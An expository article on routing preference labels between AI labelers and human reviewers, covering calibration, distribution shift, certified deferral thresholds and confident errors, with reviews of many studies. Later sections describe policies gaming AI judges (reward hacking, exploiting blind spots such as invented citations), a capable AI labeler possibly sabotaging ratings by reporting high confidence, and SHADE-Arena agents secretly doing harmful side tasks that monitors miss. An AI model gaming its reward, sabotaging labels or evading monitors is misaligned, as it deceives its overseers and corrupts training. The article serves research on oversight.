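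The confidence score may still be less useful than its overall AUROC of 0.80 implies. That figure comes from 191 items across eight sources, and some of it could come from separating hard sources from easy ones, which doesn't help a rule that sets a separate threshold for each group of sources. On the items about detecting deceptive AI behavior, the AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level.

The errors also overlapped more. These are the accuracies of individual people working without AI help on the low-confidence items:

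| | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | 43.5% | 19.3% |

The kind of task explains part of this. The fact-checking verdict was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was right, and guessing would be right half the time. Many of the harder questions had several options or an open answer, so people could disagree with a wrong AI answer and still be wrong. Ordinary online workers were also unlikely to answer graduate-level science questions correctly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues let them use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the AI.

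Preference pairs resemble the fact-checking task because they have two possible verdicts. Some also require no expertise to judge, such as which of two toasts people would enjoy more, but others require it, such as whether two drugs are safe to combine.

Routing might work better if developers used the type of question as a signal alongside the AI's confidence. All 12 of the web-search questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup, while the AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. But the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new questions.

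### Finding wrong preference labels with a reward model

The best-known test on preference data is *RLTHF*, from Microsoft, which uses a reward model instead of the labeler's confidence to pick out suspicious labels. The researchers train it on GPT-4o's labels for all the pairs and then compute a margin for each pair:

margin = r(response the AI labeler chose) − r(response it rejected)

Suppose the labeler preferred cool water to butter in 100 pairs about burns but chose butter in one other. The reward model learns to score cool water higher, so the pair where the labeler chose butter gets a negative margin. At a margin of −2, the reward model gives the labeler's choice only a 12% chance of being better. Wrong labels tend to have low margins because they conflict with the other labels. Looking for low margins finds only inconsistent mistakes. If the labeler always preferred butter, the reward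 model would learn that too, and the wrong labels would have high margins.

Sorting the pairs by margin gives a curve with a steep part at each end. The researchers find the point where the steep part at the top levels off. If this point is at +2, they reverse every label with a margin below −2 without human review, and people label the pairs just above −2. The next reward model trains on four copies of each human-labeled pair plus the AI-labeled pairs with high margins, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. The process then repeats with new human labels each round.

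With people labeling 6% of HH-RLHF, a set of about 161,000 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the resulting reward model. On TL;DR, which compares summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with people labeling 7%. Both results are on separate test pairs. On HH-RLHF, routing produced 15.9 times as much improvement per human label as giving people the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On TL;DR, it produced 5.3 times as much.

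Correcting 6% of the labels can raise a dataset's accuracy by at most 6 points, so most of the 14.9-point gain must come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs. In a test that started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF began at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 87.7% with the full method, 75.7% with no human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without the extra copies and the exclusions. The corrections therefore barely helped unless they carried extra weight in training.

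### Where the corrections came from

According to the appendix of *RLTHF*, the "human" corrections were labels already stored in the two datasets, and no reviewer took part in the experiments. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used the revised labels as the correct answers in all experiments.

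The standard matches a reward model's label on every pair, even where the original annotator chose the other response. The simulated reviewers score 100% because their answers are the standard. The original annotators match it on only 75% of HH-RLHF pairs, about the same as GPT-4o's 74.7%.

The change also limits what the 89.6% can mean. If the researchers reversed test labels at the same rate, a model that met their standard perfectly would agree with the original human labels on 75% of pairs. A model that met it 89.6% of the time would agree with them on about 70%, assuming its mistakes fell equally on changed and unchanged labels:

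0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25 = 0.70

The researchers had a reasonable motive for changing the labels. They argue that annotators make many mistakes, which would unfairly penalize their method because the mistakes are mixed in with the hard pairs it selects. They also show that the changed labels are better for training. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, a model trained with DPO on the changed HH-RLHF labels beat the starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for the original labels, 58.1% for the labels from *RLTHF*, and 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels.

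*RLTHF* is good evidence that a reward model can find inconsistent AI labels and spread corrections to similar pairs, but it assumes that people supply the right corrections. A developer who used the method would have to hire real reviewers, who would make their mistakes on the same hard pairs. The gain from 74.7% to 89.6% is therefore better read as what perfect reviewers could achieve.

### Other tests on preference data

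Later tests also look for better signals than the labeler's own uncertainty. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use three larger models to estimate how wrong a small labeler is likely to be. If the small labeler gives response A a probability p and the larger models give it μ on average, the expected squared error is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

When the labeler gives A a probability p of 0.5, s is always 0.25. When p is 0.9 but the larger models average 0.3, s is 0.57. An ordinary confidence threshold would send the first pair to a person before the second, while this rule starts with the second, where the labeler is confident but probably wrong.

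The pairs were written for invented people with different tastes, and the small labeler predicted what each would prefer. The researchers then revealed the correct label for 20% of the pairs and trained a policy on the mix. They compared it with one trained only on AI labels and one trained only on correct labels. Choosing pairs by the labeler's uncertainty closed 40–49% of the gap between these two policies in predicting people's preferences, and choosing them by expected error closed 75–86%. Both rules gave extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the labeler predicted badly. A developer with access to the larger models might also do well by using their labels, in which case the small labeler would be a weak baseline.

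*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) also checks some confident labels. Its model answers each mathematics or science question several times, and the most common answer becomes the chosen response. An oracle, whose verdicts count as correct, checks the pairs with the least agreement. It also checks pairs with high agreement if the question looks unlike those the model has already answered correctly. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6% over four rounds, compared with 36.6% when the oracle checked only the most uncertain pairs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because *CoAct* also trains on the model's own labels and on new questions it writes.

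*CoAct* gives a theoretical reason to keep the AI labels too. In its bound, an AI label with error rate ε counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label. The 7,000 accepted labels in the example, with a disagreement rate of 10%, would count as 7,000 × 0.64 = 4,480 correct labels. The bound assumes random errors, and a consistent bias could do more harm.

In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four human annotators judged 50 preference pairs of corrected sentences on which three AI judges were unanimous and 50 on which they split. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones, so disagreement between AI judges helps to find wrong labels. But the annotators reached a consensus less often on the split pairs. The percentages fit a consensus on 31 unanimous pairs and 19 split ones, which would leave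 most of the split pairs without an agreed human label to replace the AI's.

### Do human labels keep a role when the AI is more accurate?

Jain and colleagues argue that routing produces better labels than AI alone. AI raters may keep specific weaknesses that people lack, even when the AI is better on average, and a capable AI might sabotage its ratings. Humans are also more accurate by definition on questions about what people want. Values change, and Jain and colleagues doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking. Even if AI raters produce every training label, those raters will still need people to train and test them.

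The objection is that a human verdict is only a noisy measurement of what people want, and an AI may predict the underlying preference better than one more verdict does. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a stable preference and states it with probability q each time, then

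q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8

On these assumptions, an AI that predicted the stable preference 85% of the time would produce better labels than asking the person once.

AI labels can also be better than human labels for training. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for teaching classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. The AI labels produced better classifiers for three of the four base models, at a tenth of the cost, although this depended on breaking the judgment into smaller questions. The study still uses human judgment as the standard for evaluation.

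The objection is convincing against sending single pairs to single reviewers. It is much weaker against using people to set the standard and measure how well the AI meets it, because testing whether an AI predicts human preferences requires human verdicts to compare against. The worry about sabotage also supports checking labels at random more than routing, since a sabotaging AI could get a wrong label accepted by reporting high confidence.

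## What happens to calibration when the data change

A developer sets a deferral threshold using human-labeled pairs, then applies it to unlabeled ones. If the new pairs differ from the old ones (a distribution shift), the labeler may be wrong more often at the same confidence score, and the certified limit on the disagreement rate no longer holds. This shift is unavoidable in preference labeling because the policy produces different responses after every update.

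### Three kinds of change

New prompts or responses produce a covariate shift. For example, a labeler that has mostly compared recipes starts to receive tax questions, or a new policy writes answers twice as long as the old one's. The mix of pairs, P(x), changes. People would still give any particular pair the same verdict, and the labeler is as likely as before to get it right, so P(AI right | x) stays the same.

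In a conditional shift, the relation between score and correctness changes, so labels with a score of 0.85 are no longer right 85% of the time. A covariate shift can cause this. In the example of 10,000 pairs, the labeler chose a response from its own model family in 1,000 of the 3,500 pairs with a score of 0.85. It was right on 75% of those and 89% of the others. If the developer switches to a policy from that family and the labeler chooses its own family in 2,500 of the 3,500 pairs, accuracy at 0.85 falls to 79%. Updating the model behind the labeler can also change how its scores relate to correctness.

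People can also change their standards. Suppose most people once preferred a long, thorough answer to a question about train tickets and now prefer a two-line answer. The pair and the score haven't changed, but the calibration set holds a label that most people would no longer give.

### How training changes the pairs

In RLHF, the reward model learns from labels on responses that an early version of the policy wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes how well that reward model works as the policy changes. No reward model fits human preferences perfectly, so training favors accuracy on the labeled responses. Once the policy changes, a different reward model would usually fit people's preferences better on the new responses. Even unlimited labels on the old responses would not fix this.

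A calibrated confidence score has the same weakness because it reflects the labeler's average accuracy over old pairs. Early in training, a labeler might be 95% confident mostly when one response is plainly broken. Once the policy stops writing broken responses, the pairs that still score 0.95 are different, and the labeler may be right about them less often. Each policy update therefore causes a covariate shift and can also cause a conditional shift, even before training starts to favor the labeler's mistakes.

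### Same coverage, more errors

Suppose a developer wants a disagreement rate of at most 10% and has a labeler slightly better than the one in the earlier example. Nine in ten pairs come from everyday questions and the rest from medical ones. The labeler accepts 70% of each kind.

| | Wrong among accepted | Accepted pairs, old mix | Accepted pairs, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 6% | 6,300 | 3,500 |
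| Medical questions | 20% | 700 | 3,500 |
| Wrong labels in total | | 518 (7.4%) | 910 (13%) |

In a calibration set of 500 old pairs, the developer accepts 350 and finds 26 disagreements. The binomial test allows 27, so the threshold passes. Then the developer starts training the policy for a health service, and half of the prompts become medical. The disagreement rate rises to 13%, but coverage stays at 70% and reviewers still receive 3,000 pairs. The certificate was correct for the old mix, but its 10% risk of error only accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw of calibration pairs from that mix.

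*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail in this way. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, that choose among fixed options. They certified thresholds for an error rate of at most 10%, then tested them in nine changed settings, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 possible meanings, or answering familiar questions with a misleading option added. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model.

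When the score was the probability of the chosen option, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. With a trained score that also used the lead over the second-best option and the number of options, it exceeded 10% in only 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one. Both scores went through the same certification, so the improvement came from the choice of score. In the hardest settings, no threshold would have helped much. On the bank requests and a set of financial tweets, even among the 5% of answers the smaller model was most confident in, 30–60% were wrong.

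### What unlabeled pairs can't reveal

New pairs are plentiful but human labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to check calibration without the labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee calibration on new data from unlabeled pairs alone, unless further assumptions are made.

The proof needs only one example. Suppose the new pairs all look alike and all get the same score, and the labeler could be right on either 25% or 75% of them. The unlabeled data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same corrected score q. Its error is |q − 0.25| in the first case and |q − 0.75| in the second. The best choice is q = 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in both cases, because any other choice is off by more in one of them.

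Unlabeled data can still show that something has changed. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model had recently chosen each option with how often it normally did. This test detected 95–99% of the changes in class frequencies that their other detectors missed. But those changes hadn't made the model less accurate, so anyone responding to the alarms would have been looking for a problem that didn't exist. The test also doesn't transfer directly to preference pairs. If the two responses appear in random order, the labeler should choose each position about half the time, whatever the policy writes. A developer could instead track how often the labeler prefers the longer response.

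Afrin and Shihab show that checking for a drop in the labeler's overall accuracy, which requires human labels, isn't enough to detect a loss of calibration either. Suppose half the labels have a score of 0.25 and half have 0.75. If the labeler is right as often as the scores indicate, its accuracy is 50% and its calibration is perfect. If the two groups' accuracies are swapped, its accuracy is still 50%, but every score is off by 0.5.

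### Reusing old labels by weighting them

Importance weighting avoids the impossibility result by assuming that only the mix of pairs has changed. The developer counts each old pair in proportion to how much more common its kind has become:

weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the example, everyday questions went from 90% of pairs to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.56. Medical questions went from 10% to 50% and get a weight of 5. The 350 accepted calibration pairs include 315 everyday questions with 19 disagreements and 35 medical questions with 7. The weighted disagreement rate is therefore

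(19 × 0.56 + 7 × 5) / 350 = 13%

which is the new rate, found without a single new label. But the estimate now depends heavily on 35 medical pairs. A common measure of the loss, the effective sample size, is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here it is 126, so the 350 pairs give about as much information as 126 pairs from the new mix would.

Afrin and Shihab prove that weighting gives the correct expected loss on the new data if the chance of being right on a given pair stays the same and every kind of pair in the new data also occurs in the old data. In simulations that met both conditions and where weighting mattered, it reduced the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as weighting with the true proportions did.

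Weighting old questions by their resemblance to the new ones made no difference on real changes of task. The weights came from a classifier that distinguished old questions from new ones by their wording, and it usually separated them perfectly. A mathematics problem and a text to summarize share so little wording that no old questions resembled the new ones closely enough to justify extra weight. Capping extreme weights left all the weights nearly equal, and the weighted and unweighted methods both had a Brier score of 0.362.

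Preference training makes the weights easier to find. Ackermann and colleagues calculate them from the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each response, so they need no classifier:

w = [π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

Ackermann and colleagues use these weights to retrain the reward model on its original labels after every few policy updates, which led to better final policies in summarization and chatbot tests. A developer could weight a calibration set in the same way. The overlap condition holds in principle, since a language model gives every possible response some probability, but in practice the weights can become very large. If the new policy makes every token 1% more likely in two responses of 300 tokens each, the pair's weight is about 390. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so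 old labels become less useful as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the responses.

### Moving a recalibration map to a new task

Afrin and Shihab also tested how well recalibration transfers between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarization and writing code. Thirteen AI labelers rated the correctness of answers from 0 to 1. For each labeler and each of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the researchers fitted a recalibration map on 24 labeled answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from the other. This gave 448 transfers for eight small labelers, 224 for four labelers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The researchers then repeated the small labelers' 448 transfers with answers from a different model, which brought the total to 1,176.

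They counted a transfer as harmful if the new scores had a worse Brier score than the raw ones. These are the results for the first 448:

| Method | Labels used | Harmful transfers | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old task | 34% | −0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old task | 13% | −0.147 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 12% | −0.136 |
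| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 9% | −0.171 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize the drop from 34% to 9%, but that comparison changes both the method and the source of the labels. Most of the drop comes from switching to temperature scaling, which gives 13% even with labels from the old task. Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one and is unreliable with so few labels. In a fifth of the fits, it gave nearly every answer the same score. Labels from the new task clearly help Platt scaling, but for temperature scaling the difference between 13% and 9% is well within the margin of error.

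The case for new labels is stronger with better labelers. For the four labelers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling with old labels was harmful in 55% of transfers, while fitting it on 16 new labels improved the Brier score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, old labels made the Brier score worse by 0.052, while new labels improved it by 0.052 with no harmful transfers. A good labeler's raw scores are already better, so scaling fitted on another task can do more damage. The trend is tentative because it rests on only one large model.

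A new calibration map also requires a new threshold. When the researchers accepted every answer scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below that threshold. As a result, coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty for errors and abstentions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

These results are only indirect evidence about preference labels. The labelers compared each answer with a reference answer, and automatic rules, not human annotators, determined whether the labelers were right. With 40 answers per task, the result of any one transfer is also very noisy.

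### Why a threshold survived a change of models

Jung and colleagues tested their guarantee under a distribution shift and got a much more reassuring result. They divided the Chatbot Arena pairs so that the calibration and test pairs had no models in common. At every target they tried, the disagreement rate stayed within the limit in at least 90.7% of 1,000 random splits. With a target of 85% agreement, the limit held in 91.0% of splits, the same as without the shift, although coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

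This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab, because the change was much smaller. The models differed, but the prompts still came from visitors to the same website. A random half of the models also tends to resemble the other half, whereas mathematics problems don't resemble summaries. A threshold is also easier to transfer, because it works as long as the average error rate above it stays low enough, while a recalibrated score has to be right at every level. Jung and colleagues also had 500 calibration labels instead of 24, so their result depended less on luck.

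A training run falls somewhere between the two tests. The prompts may stay the same, as in Jung and colleagues' test, but the policy keeps changing in whatever direction the rewards favor, rather than being picked at random from existing models. A threshold that works after one update may therefore no longer work after fifty.

### One calibration set for several models

Developers often want to label one calibration set and use it for every model they test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. A standard correction for an AI labeler's mistakes uses its sensitivity, the share of right answers that it marks as right, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong:

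true accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a labeler has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the old policy's answers. The new policy's mistakes are more convincing, so specificity falls to 0.5. If 60% of the new policy's answers are right, the labeler marks 74% as right. Correcting for the labeler's errors with the old figures only lowers this to 73%, so the new policy still appears much better than it is.

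Fiedler found a worse case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, the AI labeler, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models with one shared calibration set widened the gap to 33 points, still in the wrong direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The labeler was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The denominator in the formula above was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. A method with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the difference as 14.9 points.

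Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before sharing a calibration set. In a preference-labeling loop, each new version of the policy is effectively a new model, so checking whether the old labels still apply requires labeling some of its responses.

Recalibrating a model's confidence on one set of questions can improve or worsen its calibration on another. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrated models' confidence in their own answers by checking whether two sampled answers agreed. The method needs no correctness labels because it assumes that answers the model repeats tend to be right. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, recalibration reduced the expected calibration error of token probabilities from 0.135 to 0.081, but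 it raised the error from 0.101 to 0.140 when the questions came from two different sets of mathematics problems. A score learned from the model's internal state had lower errors in both tests, at 0.076 and 0.095 respectively.

The best evidence for keeping one calibration throughout training comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their company's AI labeler on 1,024 responses from other models, froze it, and used its probabilities as the reward while training a small policy on mathematics. Over 25,600 of the policy's responses, the expected calibration error was 0.074, and the rewards didn't drift away from true correctness during the run. But in a separate run on problems that the policy mostly got wrong at first, the labeler gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being right, when only 17% were. These results show that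 calibration can survive some training, but they don't establish how much. The main run lasted only 100 training steps, and both runs concern answers that are objectively right or wrong.

### When people change their standards

Chatbot Arena offers an unusually direct way to measure changing standards, because visitors kept judging some of the same models for more than a year without knowing which they were. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among the same voters over time, so newcomers don't explain the change.

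Preferences between the two models were much steadier. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the share who chose the stronger model showed no trend. That share had fallen in the first months after the data began in May 2023, but there were few votes then, so the evidence for stability is strongest for the later period. An average can also hide changes that cancel out, such as more people favoring short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones. Still, the result suggests that a label like "A is better than B" stays valid longer than a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of "acceptable".

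Smaller studies give more reason for caution. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. An AI evaluator adjusted to match the first wave appeared to select ideas that were 0.29 points better in the second. But the rating of an unchanged human-written idea had risen by 0.44 points, so the apparent improvement was no greater than the drift in the raters. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers revised their grading criteria as they read a model's outputs. A new policy can therefore change people's standards just by producing kinds of responses they hadn't considered.

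To detect a change in the human standard, a developer can keep a fixed set of pairs and have people relabel some of them each round. If their verdicts change, the standard has changed, whatever the AI labeler is doing. Chen and colleagues corrected for drift in the "both are bad" votes on each model by using votes on other models' pairs, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

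### When to recalibrate, and with how many labels

How much change a threshold can tolerate depends on the gap between the certified disagreement rate and the limit. Suppose a share f of the accepted pairs is now of a kind that the calibration set didn't contain. The overall rate is

(1 − f) × certified rate + f × error rate on the new kind

If the certified rate is 8%, the limit is 10%, and the labeler guesses on the new kind, the rate reaches the limit when the new kind's share f is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 5%. A developer who certified exactly 10% has no margin. It makes sense to check again when a new task exceeds this share, when the labeler's model or prompt changes, and after any policy update that noticeably changes the responses.

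Proving that old scores are badly calibrated takes a lot of labels. The test that Afrin and Shihab designed for this detected only 13% of failures with 1,024 labels, and reducing the margin of error on each of its estimates to 0.05 takes at least 1,266 labels for each task. Checking one threshold is much cheaper, because the developer has to estimate only the disagreement rate above it. People label a random sample of the newly accepted pairs, and the binomial test from earlier decides whether the threshold stays. For a limit of 10% and a 10% risk of wrongly passing a threshold at that limit, the options include:

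| New accepted pairs | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 32% | 5% |
| 52 | 2 | 51% | 3% |
| 180 | 12 | 88% | under 1% |

All three samples usually catch the rise to 13% in the example. The smaller ones also reject many thresholds that are still fine, so people review pairs they didn't need to see. With three reviewers per pair at $1.30 a label, checking 180 pairs costs about $700. A true rate of 7.4%, as with the old mix of questions, is harder to distinguish from 10%. It would pass a check of 180 pairs only 42% of the time, and would need about 770 pairs for a 90% chance of passing.

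The developer can also test several thresholds on the same labels by fixed-sequence testing, for example 0.95 and then 0.8. If 0.95 passes and 0.8 fails, the labeler can keep working at 0.95, with lower coverage, while people label a new calibration set. Developers who use the score as a probability also need a new recalibration map. Temperature scaling on 16 new labels is a reasonable start, but 16 labels are too few to certify anything.

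Each repeated check adds to the risk of passing a bad threshold. To keep the total risk across ten checks to 10%, each check's risk must be 1% rather than 10%, which raises the minimum for each check from 22 pairs without a disagreement to 44. Checking between stretches of training therefore takes fewer human labels than checking after every update. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a schedule of this kind for a model that predicts how well proposed improvements will work. The predictor's records stay fixed during each stretch. Between stretches, the system tries out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the real results to those records. The equivalent for preference labels is to have people check the responses that the labeler rates highest. This is a good way to find mistakes that training is about to reinforce, but it can't replace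 the random sample.

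## Confident errors and the pressure of training

A confident error is a wrong AI label whose confidence score is above the deferral threshold. The developer accepts the label without human review. An ordinary shift in the data can add such errors if the labeler happens to do worse on the new pairs. Training adds them systematically, because it makes the policy write more of whatever the labeler prefers, including what the labeler prefers by mistake.

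### Chance errors, blind spots and sought-out errors

Some confident errors are chance errors. If a labeler is right on 95% of the pairs it scores at 0.95, the 5% it gets wrong may have nothing in common. The 700 wrong labels among the 7,000 accepted in the earlier example could all be chance errors, which a certified threshold allows for.

A blind spot is a kind of pair that the labeler gets wrong consistently and with high confidence. For example, a labeler might prefer any answer that cites studies, even when the studies don't exist. If only 1% of accepted pairs contain an answer that cites nonexistent studies, the blind spot adds at most one percentage point to the disagreement rate, and a developer could easily overlook it.

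Sought-out errors arise when a training algorithm, or a person trying to get past the labeler, searches through many responses and keeps the ones the labeler wrongly prefers. How common these errors become depends on how long the search lasts, so the disagreement rate on ordinary pairs can't predict it.

### Best of 64

The argument against simple deferral is that the labeler is confident in some of its wrong labels, and the developer accepts confident labels without human review. Training rewards the policy for writing what the labeler prefers, so the policy writes more and more responses that exploit the labeler's blind spots, and reviewers never see them.

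Even a simple optimizer can make a labeler's rare error common. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses cite invented studies, and the labeler ranks every such response above every honest one. The developer has the policy write 64 responses to each prompt and keeps the one the labeler ranks highest. The chance that none of the 64 cites an invented study is 0.99⁶⁴, or 0.53, so the developer keeps a flawed response 47% of the time. Yet people who checked the policy's ordinary responses would disagree with the labeler about only 1% of them. A calibration set of random pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either, since only about 2% of the pairs would include one flawed response and one honest one.

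Training repeats this selection. Suppose the policy learns to write exactly like its selected responses, and the developer keeps only the best of 4 in each round:

| Rounds of training | Responses with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 92% |

Three rounds of keeping the best of 4 have the same effect as keeping the best of 64 once, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Real policies copy their selected responses less exactly, so the flaw would spread more slowly. But some selection happens before training starts. The LLM-jp recipe, for instance, uses the highest-scoring of several responses as the chosen one in the pair.

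Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, while hidden tests determined which worked. With one program per problem, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. With the judge's favorite out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

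### Blind spots where confidence is high

GPT-5-mini's confidence did not help identify its errors on the deception-detection items in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. The model read 306 transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant in them was behaving suspiciously. It was right on 76.8%, but its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, compared with 0.81 for the best score on the wider benchmark. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore have removed right and wrong verdicts in equal proportion. The researchers tried 19 raw scores and 20 recalibrated ones. Many needed repeated samples, which only 30 transcripts had, but the average stated confidence was available for all 306 and did no better. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error of some scores from about 0.25 to 0.05 but left the AUROC near 0.50.

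The worst results came from SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and may secretly carry out a harmful one as well. GPT-5-mini was confident but right on only 59% of them, while labeling every transcript suspicious would have been right on 67%. Sending every transcript to people wouldn't have solved this, since on the 64 SHADE-Arena transcripts in the test set, the human majority was right on 42% and the AI on 58%. Better routing might still help, because people tended to spot warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI tended to catch sabotage hidden in routine steps. But the routing would need some signal other than the AI's confidence.

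*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on the outputs of models under attack. One judge's AUROC on one model's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so no choice of threshold would have helped much. People labeled only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, so the four judges would look better on a full set. The filtered set is still informative about deferral, because accepted labels have also passed one judge.

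### Which blind spots training finds

A blind spot does no harm in training if the policy never writes responses that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this by training a small policy on mathematics, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of answers that contain no solution but that some judges accept anyway. For each, they calculated its exposure before training:

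exposure = responses per training step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 20% of the time is rewarded about 2.0 times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is much better at catching it. The experiments supported this. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

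Lyu and colleagues had to plant these flaws in the policy by fine-tuning it on examples. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy had any of them. In the runs with exploitation, a flaw was rewarded at least 234 times before it took hold. At the original policy's rate, reaching that number would take more than 8,000 steps, but the runs lasted 300. The control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation.

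The runs on easy prompts showed none either. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same prompt, so a reward counts more when few of the others earn one. An accepted flaw counted about 2.6 times as much on hard prompts as on easy ones. A short training run on easy prompts may therefore leave a labeler's rarer blind spots untouched.

Ordinary policies make plausible mistakes all the time, without anyone planting them. In Zhou's main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it by DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, so the preference labels came from an AI. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between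 the acceptance rate and accuracy didn't widen.

That 20% was deliberately low, because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning. A judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. On a set of factual questions where accuracy was 89%, there was no inflation. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy often gets wrong. The result also varied by chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs.

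The general problem, called reward over-optimization, predates AI labelers. In its classic form, optimizing against a learned reward first improves the policy and then makes it worse, a pattern that Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, attributes to 2023 work by Gao and colleagues. In Wang's own tests, the initial improvement was mostly absent. Across 12 pairings of a policy and a judge on school mathematics, the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, and it fell under the weaker judges. A control that rewarded correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points.

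In these tests, better judges accepted fewer wrong answers late in training, but even the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 47–54% of them, up from 16–22% before training. The other judges ended at 76–99%.

These tests used questions with right answers, so errors were easy to count. For open-ended tasks, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before deciding produce better policies. With enough training, however, a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned to write responses that exploit weaknesses in much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the models that labeled the pairs for LLM-jp and Olmo 3.

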